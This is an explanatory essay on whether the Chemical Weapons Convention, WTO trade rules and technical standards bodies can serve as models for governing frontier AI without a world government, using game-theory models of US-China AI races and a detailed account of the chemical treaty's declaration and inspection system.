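# Chemical Weapons Control, Trade Rules and Technical Standards as Models for Governing AI Without a World Government

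## What does governing AI without a world government mean, and which precedents are offered?

International AI governance is the attempt by states, together with companies and international bodies, to set common rules for building and using artificial intelligence. No authority stands above states, so these rules depend on their consent. States have already agreed to ban chemical weapons, set rules for trade, and help write the technical specifications that let a phone from one country work in another. Researchers and campaigners now cite these arrangements as models for governing advanced AI, also known as frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

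Some critics think that only a world government could restrain AI, and that such a government would be more dangerous than AI. The best known is Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analytics company Palantir. In a conversation that the Hoover Institution recorded in October 2024, he said that controlling AI would mean stopping anyone from programming it, so "you have to, in some sense, monitor every keystroke everywhere". He said a body with that reach would be "powerful enough to control the whole world".

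Thiel's argument draws on two old novels about the Antichrist, the figure in Christian prophecy who rules the world shortly before its end. Neither novel explains very well how the ruler comes to power. Thiel argues that since 1945 he could do it by talking about Armageddon, because frightened people will give up a great deal for safety. He objects to the resulting state on mostly ordinary political grounds, because nothing outside it could check it and nobody could leave. He compared it to "East Germany with no escape". He later called "one-world governance" the default political solution to existential risks in a 2025 New York Times interview, quoted by The New World. In a podcast exchange transcribed as *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, he said that global governance of computing power "sounds even worse" than the AI danger it is meant to prevent.

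By July 2026 the claim had shifted somewhat. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an essay in which Thiel and Sam Wolfe cast AI safety researchers as unwittingly building the worldwide treaties, harmonised regulation and coordinated moratoriums that a later ruler would need. Someone could hold this view while granting that no treaty is a world government. It raises the political question of whether limited institutions grow into unlimited ones, which is separate from the technical question of whether anyone can limit AI without watching everybody who writes software. Old treaties provide some evidence on the political question.

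Thiel is open to some agreements between states. In the Hoover conversation, he said there should perhaps be trade treaties, so long as their negotiators do not believe in free trade. He also asked for a third way between Armageddon and the one-world state.

His opponents say that this third way already exists. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues that machines smarter than humanity would kill everyone, reply on its website that governments banned chemical weapons and signed nuclear arms treaties without becoming totalitarian, and that banning one more technology would add little to their power (*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*). On another page, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they call both monitoring and enforcement necessary. The R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* takes a position between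 the two. It calls a worldwide AI regulator "both unwise and unlikely to work", but holds that treaties and sanctions can help against some malicious uses, as they did with nuclear and chemical weapons.

### What each kind of authority can compel

No world government exists, in the sense of a single authority that can make law for all states and enforce it against their will. The nearest thing is the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions that every UN member must apply. But each of its five permanent members has a veto, so it cannot act against the United States or China, the two countries where the leading AI developers are based.

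A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that ratify or join it, known as states parties. A state can stay out, and arms control treaties usually let a party leave after giving notice. A treaty can require a government to destroy weapons, admit foreign inspectors or make certain acts a crime at home, where its own police and courts enforce the law. If the government refuses to comply, the other parties can expose it, withhold benefits or impose sanctions, but they cannot simply overrule it.

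States act together through international organisations. *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 Institute for Law & AI literature review by Maas and Villalobos, uses the term broadly to cover formal organisations with a founding document, small secretariats that serve a treaty, and informal groups such as the G7. An organisation can collect reports, send inspectors where its members have agreed to admit them, and publish what they find. Chatham House, the London foreign-affairs institute, judges that international institutions lack enforcement power. Only member states can enforce a finding, and they may choose not to.

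Technical standards are the least binding of the three models. A technical standard is an agreed specification or procedure, such as the format of a data packet or the steps of a safety test, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A firm can ignore a voluntary standard, but its products may not work with other firms' products, or large customers may refuse to buy them.

### The three precedents

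The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997 and has 193 parties, according to the notes to *Article III* of the draft AI treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website. It prohibits the use, development and spread of chemical weapons, with narrow exemptions. A permanent body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, inspects sites, monitors the destruction of stockpiles and helps states prepare for attacks. Parties are under pressure to comply because inspectors might catch them cheating and other parties might then respond.

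The World Trade Organization dates from 1995 and has more than 160 members, which account for nearly all world trade. It exists to hold members to the tariff limits they have negotiated and to stop them from discriminating among one another's goods. The pressure to comply is commercial. If a member loses a case and does not change its policy, the winning government may impose extra tariffs with the organisation's permission. Governments join because membership gives them better access to other members' markets.

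The standards bodies are more varied. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has one national standards institute per country as a member. The International Telecommunication Union is a UN agency of states, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association, and the Internet Engineering Task Force is open to anyone who wants to help write internet protocols. All of them exist to make products compatible, and often safer. Customers and other manufacturers press companies to follow the standards, and regulators sometimes do so by writing a standard into law.

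Greenspon (2020), in *Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems*, listed the trade organisation and ISO among eleven past arrangements that might offer lessons for AI governance. Greenspon also identified four features of a problem that shape the rules it needs: how active non-state actors are, how hard the field is to enter, how much national security is at stake, and how easily someone can escape regulation by moving elsewhere. For AI, these features depend on how developers build it.

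### What the comparison needs to know about AI

Developers train an AI model by running a program that works through an enormous body of text and other data, adjusting billions of numbers, called model weights, until its predictions improve. The finished system consists of these weights. Training uses compute, or processing power, which engineers count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. The total FLOP is a rough measure of the size of a training run, and a treaty could use it to set a numerical threshold.

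Frontier AI computing relies on specialised chips. Scott Alexander writes in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that one of these, Nvidia's H100, costs about $40,000, and that the largest successful training run on scattered machines has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), his account of a proposed joint US-Chinese regime for AI, he notes that few companies can design such chips (Nvidia in the United States, Huawei in China) and few factories can produce them, among them TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. There are also few frontier developers, mostly American firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, along with Chinese ones such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

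This is a change from 2020, when Greenspon described the barriers to entering AI as relatively low, lower than for advanced biochemicals. That is still true for adapting an existing model, but not for training a leading one. Alexander puts the cost of training even the latest open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, at more than $100 million.

But this scarcity applies to training a model, not to copying it. A trained model is a file that people can copy like any other, and once a developer has published the weights, no inspector can recall them. The hardware needed for a given level of ability also falls over time, and Alexander expects that systems which now take city-sized data centres to train may one day need only the equipment of a university laboratory. Thiel's picture of a watcher at every keyboard therefore poorly describes what overseeing frontier training would take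 in 2026, though it could become more accurate.

### Three senses of "model"

People mean different things when they call the Chemical Weapons Convention a model for governing AI, so an objection to one meaning may not apply to the others.

Some people cite a precedent only to show that coordination is possible. A speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a draft treaty, said that precedents do not show the task to be easy, only that the proposed measures are "not totally unprecedented". One good case is enough to answer someone who says that states never accept intrusive limits without a world government over them. It is a much weaker answer to someone who says that AI is special, and the speaker conceded part of that point by acknowledging that the market for AI is far larger than the market for the technologies states have restricted before.

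Other proposals use a precedent as a design to copy. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets out a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles taken from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Article III* likewise commits its parties to creating a new international AI body and cites the chemical weapons organisation as a precedent. Copying requires the closest match between the two fields, because whatever made the original work must also be present in AI. If chemical inspections succeed because inspectors can find and sample chemicals, an AI version needs something they can find and sample too.

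Designers of AI rules could also borrow single features, such as short-notice inspection from the chemical treaty, loss of market access from trade law, and certification (a formal finding that a product or firm meets a standard) from the standards bodies. This requires less overall similarity between the fields than copying a whole system would. The risk is that a borrowed feature may not work without the others it depends on. For example, a right to inspect achieves little if nobody acts on what the inspectors find.

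The fullest study of how such comparisons work is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of the analogy usually point out that a nuclear weapon is one narrow kind of military hardware, while AI is software with uses across the whole economy, is built largely by private firms, and provokes disagreement about how dangerous it is. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that much of researchers' use of the analogy does not depend on similarity. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence and stability, which help them specify how rivalry over AI differs from the Cold War.

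Some precedents serve as warnings. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946, would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body. Hatz reports one interpretation in which the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. On this interpretation, the lesson for AI is that a rival will not sign an agreement that keeps it in second place. Hatz thinks even failed plans are useful because they make equally bold proposals respectable today. The physicist Niels Bohr, for example, argued for international control to Churchill and Roosevelt in person.

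This seems right as a defence of studying nuclear history, but a vocabulary, a warning and a wider imagination are not evidence that an institution copied from another field would work for AI. Hatz's review also included only works that draw on the nuclear case and make recommendations from it, so it leans towards researchers who already thought the comparison worth making. Some of them are still cautious. Zaidi and Dafoe, whom Hatz cites, point out that nuclear history is a sample of one. Adding chemicals, trade and standards helps, but the sample is still small.

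The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, remains the more common comparison, and Hatz lists ten works that discuss it as a model for AI. The agency sets safety standards and checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, so it already deals with a technology that is both useful and potentially catastrophic. The rivalry between the United States and China also resembles the one between the United States and the Soviet Union, and advanced chips seem comparable to enriched uranium as a scarce input that an agency could track. OpenAI's leaders proposed an oversight body of this type in 2023. Yet most studies of the idea stress its limits. Chips give off no radiation, published model weights have no nuclear counterpart, and no AI disaster has produced the shared alarm that followed Hiroshima. Another common objection is that private companies play the leading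 role in AI. In this respect the chemical treaty is arguably the closer match, since its inspectors visit ordinary commercial plants.

A single agency is only one of the proposed forms. Maas and Villalobos counted 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them by function into seven groups: scientific consensus-building, political consensus-building, coordination of regulation, enforcement of restrictions, emergency response, joint research, and the sharing of benefits. Only the enforcement bodies come close to what Thiel fears. The chemical weapons organisation would belong with them and the standards bodies with coordination, while the trade organisation does some of both. Maas and Villalobos also describe approaches that don't require a new institution. A jurisdiction with a large market can regulate alone, and its rules have effects abroad, or states can apply existing international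 law to AI or adapt the organisations they already have. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) thinks some fragmentation is inevitable whatever states choose. Scholars call the likely result a regime complex, meaning several overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no hierarchy among them.

Maas and Villalobos caution that proposals relying on organisations set up decades ago may often underestimate how much conditions have changed since. This caution applies to every precedent here. States now tend to extend existing norms and bodies rather than create new ones, and American policy has moved from treaties towards non-binding agreements. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the World Trade Organization both took effect within a few years of the end of the Cold War, when large treaties were easier to agree.

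## Why would states keep an agreement that nobody can force on them?

States often keep treaties that nobody can force on them, and in the early 1980s political scientists tried to explain why. They used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, argued that self-interested states with no authority above them still prefer to decide jointly when deciding separately gives them results that they all want to avoid. Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, summarized the view of Stein and like-minded scholars that international rules could have a real effect without a central authority, but only where states acting alone miss an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none. Haggard and Simmons, in *Theories of international regimes*, later recalled that the sharp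 contrast between "anarchy" among states and authority within them had come to seem overdrawn. Thiel relies on much the same contrast when he presents a choice between Armageddon and a one-world state.

Keohane, in *After Hegemony*, distinguished cooperation from harmony. In harmony, each state's preferred policy already suits the others, so they need no agreement. Cooperation requires states to change their behaviour, so they always have some incentive to change it back. The strength of that incentive depends on the situation. Stein used "coordination" for cases where states mainly want to avoid a clash, and "collaboration" for cases where each is tempted to exploit the others' restraint. Duncan Snidal made a similar distinction in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) and warned against treating every international problem as a Prisoners' Dilemma, the harder of the two.

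### Choosing a shared standard

Suppose two states must each choose technical standard A or B for a product. State 1 already builds to A, and State 2 to B. Each cell gives State 1's payoff, then State 2's.

| | State 2 chooses A | State 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 chooses A** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **State 1 chooses B** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Once both states have settled on A, State 1 gets 4 and State 2 gets 3. State 2 would have preferred B, but either state would get only 1 if it switched alone. Because neither can do better by switching alone, the outcome is called a Nash equilibrium. Both settling on B is also a Nash equilibrium.

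An agreement of this sort needs no inspectors, because a state that left would hurt itself, and it would have no reason to leave secretly. States quarrel earlier, over whose standard to adopt, and the state with the larger industry or the earlier start will often win. The agreement could still break down if the payoffs changed. For example, State 2 would leave if its home market grew until its payoff from leaving reached 3.5.

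### Resisting the temptation to cheat

Suppose two states have agreed to give up a weapon, but each would be better off secretly keeping it while the other disarms. If both comply, each gets a reward R of 3. If both cheat, each gets the punishment payoff P of 1. A state that cheats alone gets the temptation payoff T of 5 and leaves its partner with the sucker's payoff S of 0.

| | State 2 complies | State 2 cheats |
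|---|---|---|
| **State 1 complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **State 1 cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two states face a prisoner's dilemma. If the other state complies, a state gets 5 by cheating and 3 by complying. If the other state cheats, a state gets 1 by cheating and 0 by complying. Both therefore cheat and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 if they had complied. If they play only once, promising to comply doesn't change this outcome.

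However, states usually deal with each other many times, so they can reciprocate. Each keeps the agreement as long as the other does, and withdraws the benefits if the other breaks it. Robert Axelrod, an American political scientist, tested this idea in computer tournaments with these same four payoffs and described the tournaments in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). The winning program, tit for tat, complied in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move.

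How patient must a state be for this to work? Let δ be the weight it gives to the next round compared with the present one, so δ = 0.9 makes 10 points next round worth 9 points now. Suppose each state complies until it discovers cheating and then cheats forever, and that discovery takes k rounds.

A state that always complies receives R in every round, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat receives T for k rounds and P in every round after that, worth

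T(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) + Pδ^k/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) shows that complying is at least as good when R ≥ T − δ^k(T − P), which rearranges to

**δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).**

With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If the other side discovers cheating after one round, a δ of 0.5 is enough, so even a fairly short-sighted government would comply. If discovery takes four rounds, δ must be at least 0.84, the fourth root of 0.5. If discovery takes one round but the temptation rises from 5 to 20, the right-hand side becomes 17/19, so δ must be at least about 0.89. With both the larger temptation and the four-round delay, δ must be at least about 0.97.

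Slow detection therefore weakens an agreement in the same way as high stakes. Increasing the detection delay, k, from one round to four is about as bad as raising the temptation from 5 to nearly 14. Inspectors are useful because they can shorten this delay, even though they have no power to punish anyone. *The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982) explained the rise and decline of international rules by rational calculation. Better information about what others are doing is a large part of what governments gain from such rules.

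Permanent retaliation is the harshest punishment available, and milder ones work only if states are more patient. A state facing tit for tat could alternate between cheating and complying, and with Axelrod's payoffs δ must be at least two-thirds to make that unprofitable. But harsh threats are less believable, because retaliation also hurts the state that carries it out. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, made this problem central to *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). He argues that a treaty has to enforce itself, meaning that the parties must want to carry out the punishment when the time comes.

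The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how long the delay can be. It has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme from the treaty's entry into force in 1975 until the early 1990s. If each year counts as a round and the delay is seventeen years, even a state that discounts the next year by only 5% has a δ^k of about 0.42, below the 0.5 needed in the example.

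### When cheating brings a lasting lead

The formula assumes that the victim can still retaliate after discovering the cheating. Suppose instead that a state that cheats for m rounds gains a permanent lead, worth 5 to it in every later round whatever anyone else does. Cheating then yields 5 in every round and complying yields 3, so no value of δ makes compliance the better choice. Patience may even make cheating more attractive, since most of the value of a permanent lead lies in the future.

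Later punishment cannot deter cheating here, so the other states must detect it and respond before the lead becomes permanent. If detection takes k rounds and an effective response takes another r, then k + r must be smaller than m. The earlier condition must also hold, with k + r in place of k. A treaty can speed up detection, or it can lengthen m by removing the materials and equipment that a cheat would need for a quick breakout.

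### Standards, trade and chemical weapons on this scale

Technical standards are among the easiest agreements to keep without enforcement. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, treats standard-setting as a coordination game and a race for capabilities as a prisoner's dilemma. It places the adoption of safe practices between the two, as a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, both players do best when both hold back, so neither gains by racing while the other holds back, but each would rather race than hold back alone.

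Trade agreements are harder to keep than technical standards because each government is tempted to protect its own industries while others keep their markets open. But exporters soon notice a new tariff (k is low), one tariff rarely changes the balance of power (T is modest), and governments expect to go on trading for decades (δ is high). Trade law also authorises retaliation. A hidden subsidy is harder to deter because it takes longer to find.

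Chemical disarmament is harder still, because a state can hide a stockpile or a production line. Without inspectors, k could be many years. But the temptation to cheat is limited. Chemical weapons can kill large numbers of people, but troops can wear protective equipment, and a victim with strong conventional or nuclear forces can retaliate. A secret stockpile would seldom give its owner a permanent lead over a major power, so a late discovery still leaves time to respond. This makes the chemical treaty weaker evidence about AI. It shows that states can keep an agreement when cheating is hard to detect, but it hardly tests whether they would do so when cheating might give the cheater a permanent lead.

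### Which game is AI development?

Much of the AI literature asks this question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, presents a simple model in which the answer depends on four numbers. Two countries each choose either a baseline pace of development or a faster one with less attention to risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a smaller chance, x, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents a catastrophe such as losing control of the system.

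Accelerating alone raises a country's expected winnings by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain exceeds c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, mutual restraint becomes stable and the race is a stag hunt, a type of coordination game. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, the gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, and one country's payoffs are as follows.

| | Cost c = 1 | Cost c = 3 |
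|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 | 6 |
| It accelerates alone | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| It alone keeps to the baseline | 3.4 | 1.4 |

When c is 1, a country does best by accelerating while its rival holds back, but when c is 3, it does best if both hold back. If the rival accelerates, however, accelerating beats the baseline by 1.6 in both columns (last two rows), because the country bears the shared cost either way. A government that expected its rival to race regardless could therefore race too, even if it were terrified of AI.

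Those who see the race as a stag hunt accept this and draw a hopeful conclusion from it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) assign each side a payoff of 5 if neither races, 3 to a side that races alone and 0 to the side it leaves behind. They rank a mutual race below racing alone but above being left behind. Both sides then prefer mutual restraint to cheating, but they lack assurance about each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think leading nations that came to understand the risks would find international regulation far from unrealistic. Their argument depends on mutual restraint being worth more than racing alone, which their opponents dispute.

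Skeptics of such an agreement think the prize for winning the race is larger, or the added risk smaller. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called a safety treaty "fanciful" in a 2024 essay. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, quotes him in order to dispute that view. An article on China-US Focus describes relations between China and the United States as a prisoner's dilemma in which Washington has shifted from restraint to acceleration and put its own interests first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts this reasoning into a formula. With probability π, the first AGI is safe and its owner takes nearly the whole value V. Otherwise, a global catastrophe causes a loss of D. Leaving aside investment costs, the leader's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D. If π is 0.9, V is 100 and D is 500, that comes to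 90 − 50 = 40. A rival that held back would face the same 10% chance of catastrophe and gain almost nothing if the AGI were safe.

### Can repetition help if AGI arrives only once?

Abraham and colleagues also examine a repeated version of the game. The game ends when AGI arrives, and in each round there is some probability p that it does not. The countries can sustain restraint if they can punish each other, p is close enough to 1, and they are better off in the meantime all staying at the baseline than all racing.

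Here p replaces the δ in the earlier formula. In the column where c is 1, ignoring any profits earned before AGI arrives, the temptation is 6.6, the reward 6 and the punishment 5, so the condition is p^k ≥ (6.6 − 6)/(6.6 − 5) = 0.375. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in any year, p is 0.8, and restraint holds if each side would discover the other's acceleration within four years (0.8^4 ≈ 0.41) but not if it would take five (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). If the yearly chance is 50%, restraint holds if discovery takes one year but not if it takes two. Nobody knows the true values, but the example shows why people who expect AGI soon have less faith in reciprocity.

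Root (2026) is more pessimistic about repetition in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper. His one-shot game between the United States and China ends in mutual sabotage, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control. So frequent meetings between the two governments are not enough to make Axelrod's result apply to AI.

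### How large must the danger be?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) try to quantify how much states would have to fear catastrophe before they stopped racing. In their model, a state can race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make development safe. They measure the harm from a catastrophe, C, relative to the value of winning safely, which they set at 1. W measures how much more the winner gets than the loser, on a scale from 0 to 1.

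The researchers' formulas give two thresholds for C when two states are level, the winner takes everything and both are fairly sure what it takes to build the system. Below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does (Preemption). Above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). Between the two, each pauses only if it expects the other to pause (Trust). Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. Keeping it at 1 but doubling the uncertainty about the technology lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can then be confident that a sprint would succeed.

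Their fourth situation, Subversion, arises when one state is ahead. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states choose the same policy, it will pause regardless of what its rival does once C exceeds about 1.4. The laggard will keep racing until C reaches about 3.6, because its best chance of catching up is to cut corners while the leader waits. The laggard is therefore harder to persuade. Salib (2026) starts from a similar difficulty in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. He argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently second, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual agreement.

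Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium could serve each state's self-interest, and that growing alarm is bringing the necessary conditions closer. The first claim follows from their model, but the second is much less well supported. It rests on open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park and an executive order by President Biden that Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven contributors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

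### Is restraint rational for the United States and China?

In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published in the law and security journal Just Security in November 2026, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. This would be false in an ordinary one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where each state does better by cheating. Restraint can be rational if the danger of unrestrained development outweighs the potential gain, or if the two states will deal with each other repeatedly and can detect cheating in time to respond. Calling restraint rational therefore requires a judgement about the payoffs, which game theory cannot supply.

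President Trump appears to make the opposite judgement. According to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), he has repeatedly declared that the nation that leads on AI "wins", and warned that regulation would help China. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go further and argue that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They say American courts would make American companies obey, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own side did not, much as Germany evaded the Treaty of Versailles.

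In terms of the formula, Dodge and Hochberg claim that k differs between the two countries. Courts, journalists and employees would quickly expose cheating in the United States, but cheating in China might stay hidden for years. This is a serious objection to a treaty that depends on each government policing itself, but a weaker one to a treaty that gives both sides the same access to each other's sites. It also doesn't show that China would rather have both sides race than have both hold back.

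Whether states would keep an agreement depends largely on whether a lead in AI would last. James Fearon, in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, doubts that AGI would let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival or block its missiles completely. No one could test such a first strike properly, and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its weapons. So even a state with a huge economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear peer. If Fearon is right, a state that discovered cheating late would be worse off but could usually still compete.

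Advances in AI have also tended to spread to rivals. An article in Lawfare points out that Google published its design for the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, in 2017, and that OpenAI then used it to overtake Google. Copying can change the game without making anyone more afraid. In the RAND example with c at 1, suppose copying raises the second country's payoff from 2 to 6. The gain from accelerating alone then falls from 1.6 to 0.8, which is less than the cost, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game. But past copying is weak evidence about a system that could improve itself faster than rivals could copy it.

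Governments also act on the payoffs they think they face. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, warns that a state might attack a rival because it fears an AI-enabled first strike, even if such a strike is not technically feasible. In theory, cooperation is most likely when both sides understand the danger accurately, and the model by Abraham and colleagues assumes that they do. A government that privately thinks the risk is small will see a prisoner's dilemma where its partner sees a stag hunt, and the partner cannot directly observe that belief.

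An agreement would therefore have to rest on observable behaviour. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, because restraint is rational only when each side is confident that the other is constrained too. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, rejects that possibility. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News in September 2026, as the Associated Press reported. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, disagree, arguing that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. If Sacks is right, even a stag hunt would probably end in a race, because neither side could safely restrain itself first.

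## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention check compliance?

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments report on their own chemical industries and international inspectors check the reports. Any government can also have inspectors sent to a place that nobody reported. The full text, in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)'s *Chemical Weapons Convention*, has 24 articles and three annexes. The Verification Annex contains most of the working detail. The annexes have the same legal force as the articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*.

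### A ban that depends on purpose

Each state party promises never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, and never to help anyone else do so. The treaty defines these weapons by purpose rather than by a list, a rule lawyers call the general purpose criterion. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. A toxic chemical, or a precursor (an ingredient used to make one), counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

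The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. Armed forces may use toxic substances for jobs that don't depend on their toxicity, such as fuelling a rocket. Police may use tear gas to control riots, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare.

Chlorine, for example, is on none of the treaty's lists, and a waterworks can store it by the tonne. But an army that fills a shell with chlorine has made a chemical weapon. Because outsiders cannot see intentions, it matters that the treaty also tests whether the types and quantities of chemicals fit their stated purpose. A laboratory that says it tests gas masks but keeps half a tonne of nerve agent has far more than it needs for that work.

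Because the ban depends on purpose, it already covers agents that nobody has invented yet. A change that took effect in June 2020 added four entries to the treaty's most restrictive list, including Novichok-type nerve agents. Making those agents as weapons was already illegal, but the change brought them under the rules on declaration (a party's formal report of what the treaty covers) and inspection.

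States can update the lists far more easily than the ban. A single negative vote defeats an amendment to the articles, but a change to the lists passes if the OPCW's Executive Council recommends it and no party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, a two-thirds vote of the parties can still approve the change. Even an uncontested change can take about a year from proposal to entry into force.

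### The three schedules

The lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals governments must report and which plants inspectors visit. They sort chemicals by how dangerous they are as weapons and how much ordinary industry needs them.

| Class | Examples | Declare a site above | Inspect a site above | Longest routine visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | 100 g a year | Every declared facility | Depends on the risk |
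| Schedule 2 | BZ (an incapacitating agent) | 1 kg | 10 kg | 96 hours |
| | Other toxic chemicals, such as amiton | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 96 hours |
| | Precursors, such as thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 24 hours |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | 200 tonnes in all, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 24 hours |

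Schedule 1 chemicals have little or no peaceful use. A state may have them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection. It may never hold more than one tonne of them in total or acquire more than one tonne in a year. It must make most of what it needs at one small facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres and the larger vessels together may not exceed 500. Inspectors can measure a vessel, so the vessel limits are easier to check than a promise about output.

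A state may also make up to 10 kg a year for protective purposes at one further site. Research, medical and pharmaceutical facilities may each make up to 10 kg a year, and those that make less than 100 g are exempt from declaration and inspection. The exemption does not cover protective work, presumably because it is the closest to weapons work.

A hundred grams of nerve agent could kill many people, although it would be of little use to an army. At that scale, the treaty relies on each country's own police. It bans chemical weapons for everyone but sends inspectors only to larger producers, which is far less than the total surveillance that Thiel thinks a ban on AI would require.

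### An ordinary chemical plant

States that own chemical weapons have the heaviest duties. Within 30 days of joining, a state must declare its weapons, where it keeps them, and every plant that has produced them since 1946. Inspectors check the declaration on site and watch the destruction, and the owner may move the weapons only to a destruction plant. The owner must pay for the destruction, which originally had to be finished within ten years of the treaty taking effect. For most parties, though, the treaty mainly affects commercial industry.

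Suppose a company in India makes 40 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, a solvent for inks and dyes that is also a precursor of mustard gas. The treaty binds India, which must bind the company through its own law. Each party must make the banned activities a crime, both on its territory and for its citizens abroad. It must also set up a National Authority, an office that deals with the OPCW and other parties. Explanatory text accompanying India's Chemical Weapons Convention Act of 2000, on the legal site Indian Kanoon, describes the burden of collecting data continuously and on time from industrial units across the country.

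The plant makes more than one tonne, so India must declare it. India must report what the plant did within 90 days after the end of each year, and what the plant plans to do at least 60 days before the next year begins. If the company later decides to make an extra batch, India must report that at least five days before production starts.

A declaration gives the plant's owner, address and capacity, how much of the chemical the plant made, used, imported and exported, and what the chemical was for. India also reports national totals for each Schedule 2 chemical, with imports and exports broken down by country. If India reported selling 15 tonnes to Germany and Germany reported buying five, the OPCW would have a reason to ask questions.

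The plant also makes more than 10 tonnes, the threshold for inspection. The OPCW must make its first visit to a newly declared site of this kind within a year. The inspectors assess how toxic the site's chemicals are, how much it stores, and how easily someone could convert it to making weapons. Their assessment helps determine how often the OPCW returns, up to two routine visits a year. India and the OPCW will usually also sign a facility agreement, which settles in advance which areas inspectors may enter and how they may take samples. The OPCW times its visits so that the company cannot predict them.

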